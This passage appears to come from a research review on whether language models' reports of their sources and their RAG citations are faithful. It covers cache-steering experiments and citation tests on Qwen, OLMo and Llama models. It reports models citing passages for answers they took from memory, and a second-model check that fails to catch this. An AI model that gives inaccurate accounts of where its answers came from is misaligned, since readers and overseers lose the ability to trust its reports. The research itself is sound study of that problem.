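Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cache responsible. For the two smaller models, they calculated the average difference **d** between the values stored with a supporting document and those stored with an irrelevant one, separately for each layer and for the question and the answer. They added or subtracted a multiple of it:

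$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}\pm\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

They fitted **d** on some relations and tested it on others. With *α* at 3, this steering changed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports for each of the four kinds of document. Random directions of the same length changed at most 1.1 percent. With *α* at 1, which matches the average natural difference, the steering changed 0 to 43 percent, depending on the model and document.

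In another test, without such exaggeration, the researchers copied only the components of the keys and values that lie along the fitted directions. This changed 97.9 percent of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's. Copying everything else changed only 1.1 percent of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's, which is strong evidence that those components are responsible for the effect. When the researchers blocked other directions that accounted for a similar amount of the difference, at least 94.7 percent of reports still changed.

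The same value directions also influence the answer itself. Steering along them during the answer, against the prompt's instruction, switched 71 percent of OLMo's answers and 51 percent of Qwen's from the document's value to the remembered one. Steering the opposite way switched 85 percent of OLMo's answers and 73 percent of Qwen's from the remembered value to the document's. Random directions switched at most 4.1 percent of answers, except in one case where they switched 24 percent.

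Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that models' reports of their sources are generally accurate. They also leave open whether the stored information marks the source the model used or only whether the document contained an answer. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" reports "context", but it may have answered from its weights. A further experiment kept the same false document and changed only the instruction about which source to trust. Steering along that difference also changed the reports, but the instruction had changed the answers too, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

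The study gives some indirect evidence about whether the model's reports of its source are accurate. "Tokyo" can only have come from the document, and "Paris" after a sentence about snow only from the weights. The researchers kept only the runs with the expected answer and report, which made up 92 to 100 percent of runs in nearly every condition. The exception was OLMo 7B with irrelevant facts, at 81 to 82 percent, where most of the excluded runs were refusals. So the reports were usually right when only one source could have supplied the answer. But a model, like a probe, could get them right just by detecting whether the document answers the question.

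### How far to trust a citation

Retrieval systems usually have the model cite a passage for each claim, which is also a kind of source report. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined what determines whether Llama 3.1 8B adds a citation. They ran questions with a document stating the answer and with an unrelated document, and copied internal vectors between the two runs. For the question about Uganda's capital, copying the vector at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. The vector at the answer itself was not among the most influential.

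They conclude that the model relies heavily on whether a name in the question also appears in the document, and that citing a source may be a separate process from producing the answer. However, the unrelated documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was a reliable cue in this test. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether the name alone is enough. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the idea that the two processes are separate remains a hypothesis.

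Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that a few copied words can change which document a model cites. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

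This happened for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model almost never cited the altered passage for the claim. Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. The test could probably have detected an improvement of seven points. The only significant difference was that one agent scored three points worse on the web page set.

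Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful. That goes too far, because a citation may have named the right source originally even if a four-word change can move it. As they acknowledge, the altered passage also contains the claim's wording, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

*Cited but Unused* uses the altered values described earlier to measure more directly how often models cite a source for an answer from memory. The table gives percentages for the four larger models.

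| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, with a citation | Claims from the passages, with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. But the rates in the second column depend on the size of the alteration. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6 percent when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3 percent when it was more than a century off, which made it easier to reject as implausible.

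An earlier version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the rates. For example, the model could still get the true year from the title "2016 Summer Olympics" after the year in the text had been changed to 2029. Qwen2.5 14B often detected the alterations. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave the passage's value, stated the one it had memorized and disputed the source, which gives a reader more information than a citation does.

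The usual automatic check, which asks a second model whether the passages support the claim, separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance. *Cited but Unused* attributes this to models choosing citations that agree with what they remember. That explanation fits ordinary use, where a passage stating the correct answer supports the claim whether the model read the answer there or remembered it, but not this test. When Qwen2.5 7B gave remembered values, none of the passages it cited for them still contained those values, so the checking model evidently missed the contradictions.

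Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages worked better, with an average AUC of 0.79. But at most 45 percent of the claims this method flagged came from memory, so if a system used it to warn readers about misleading citations, most of the warnings would be about sound ones.
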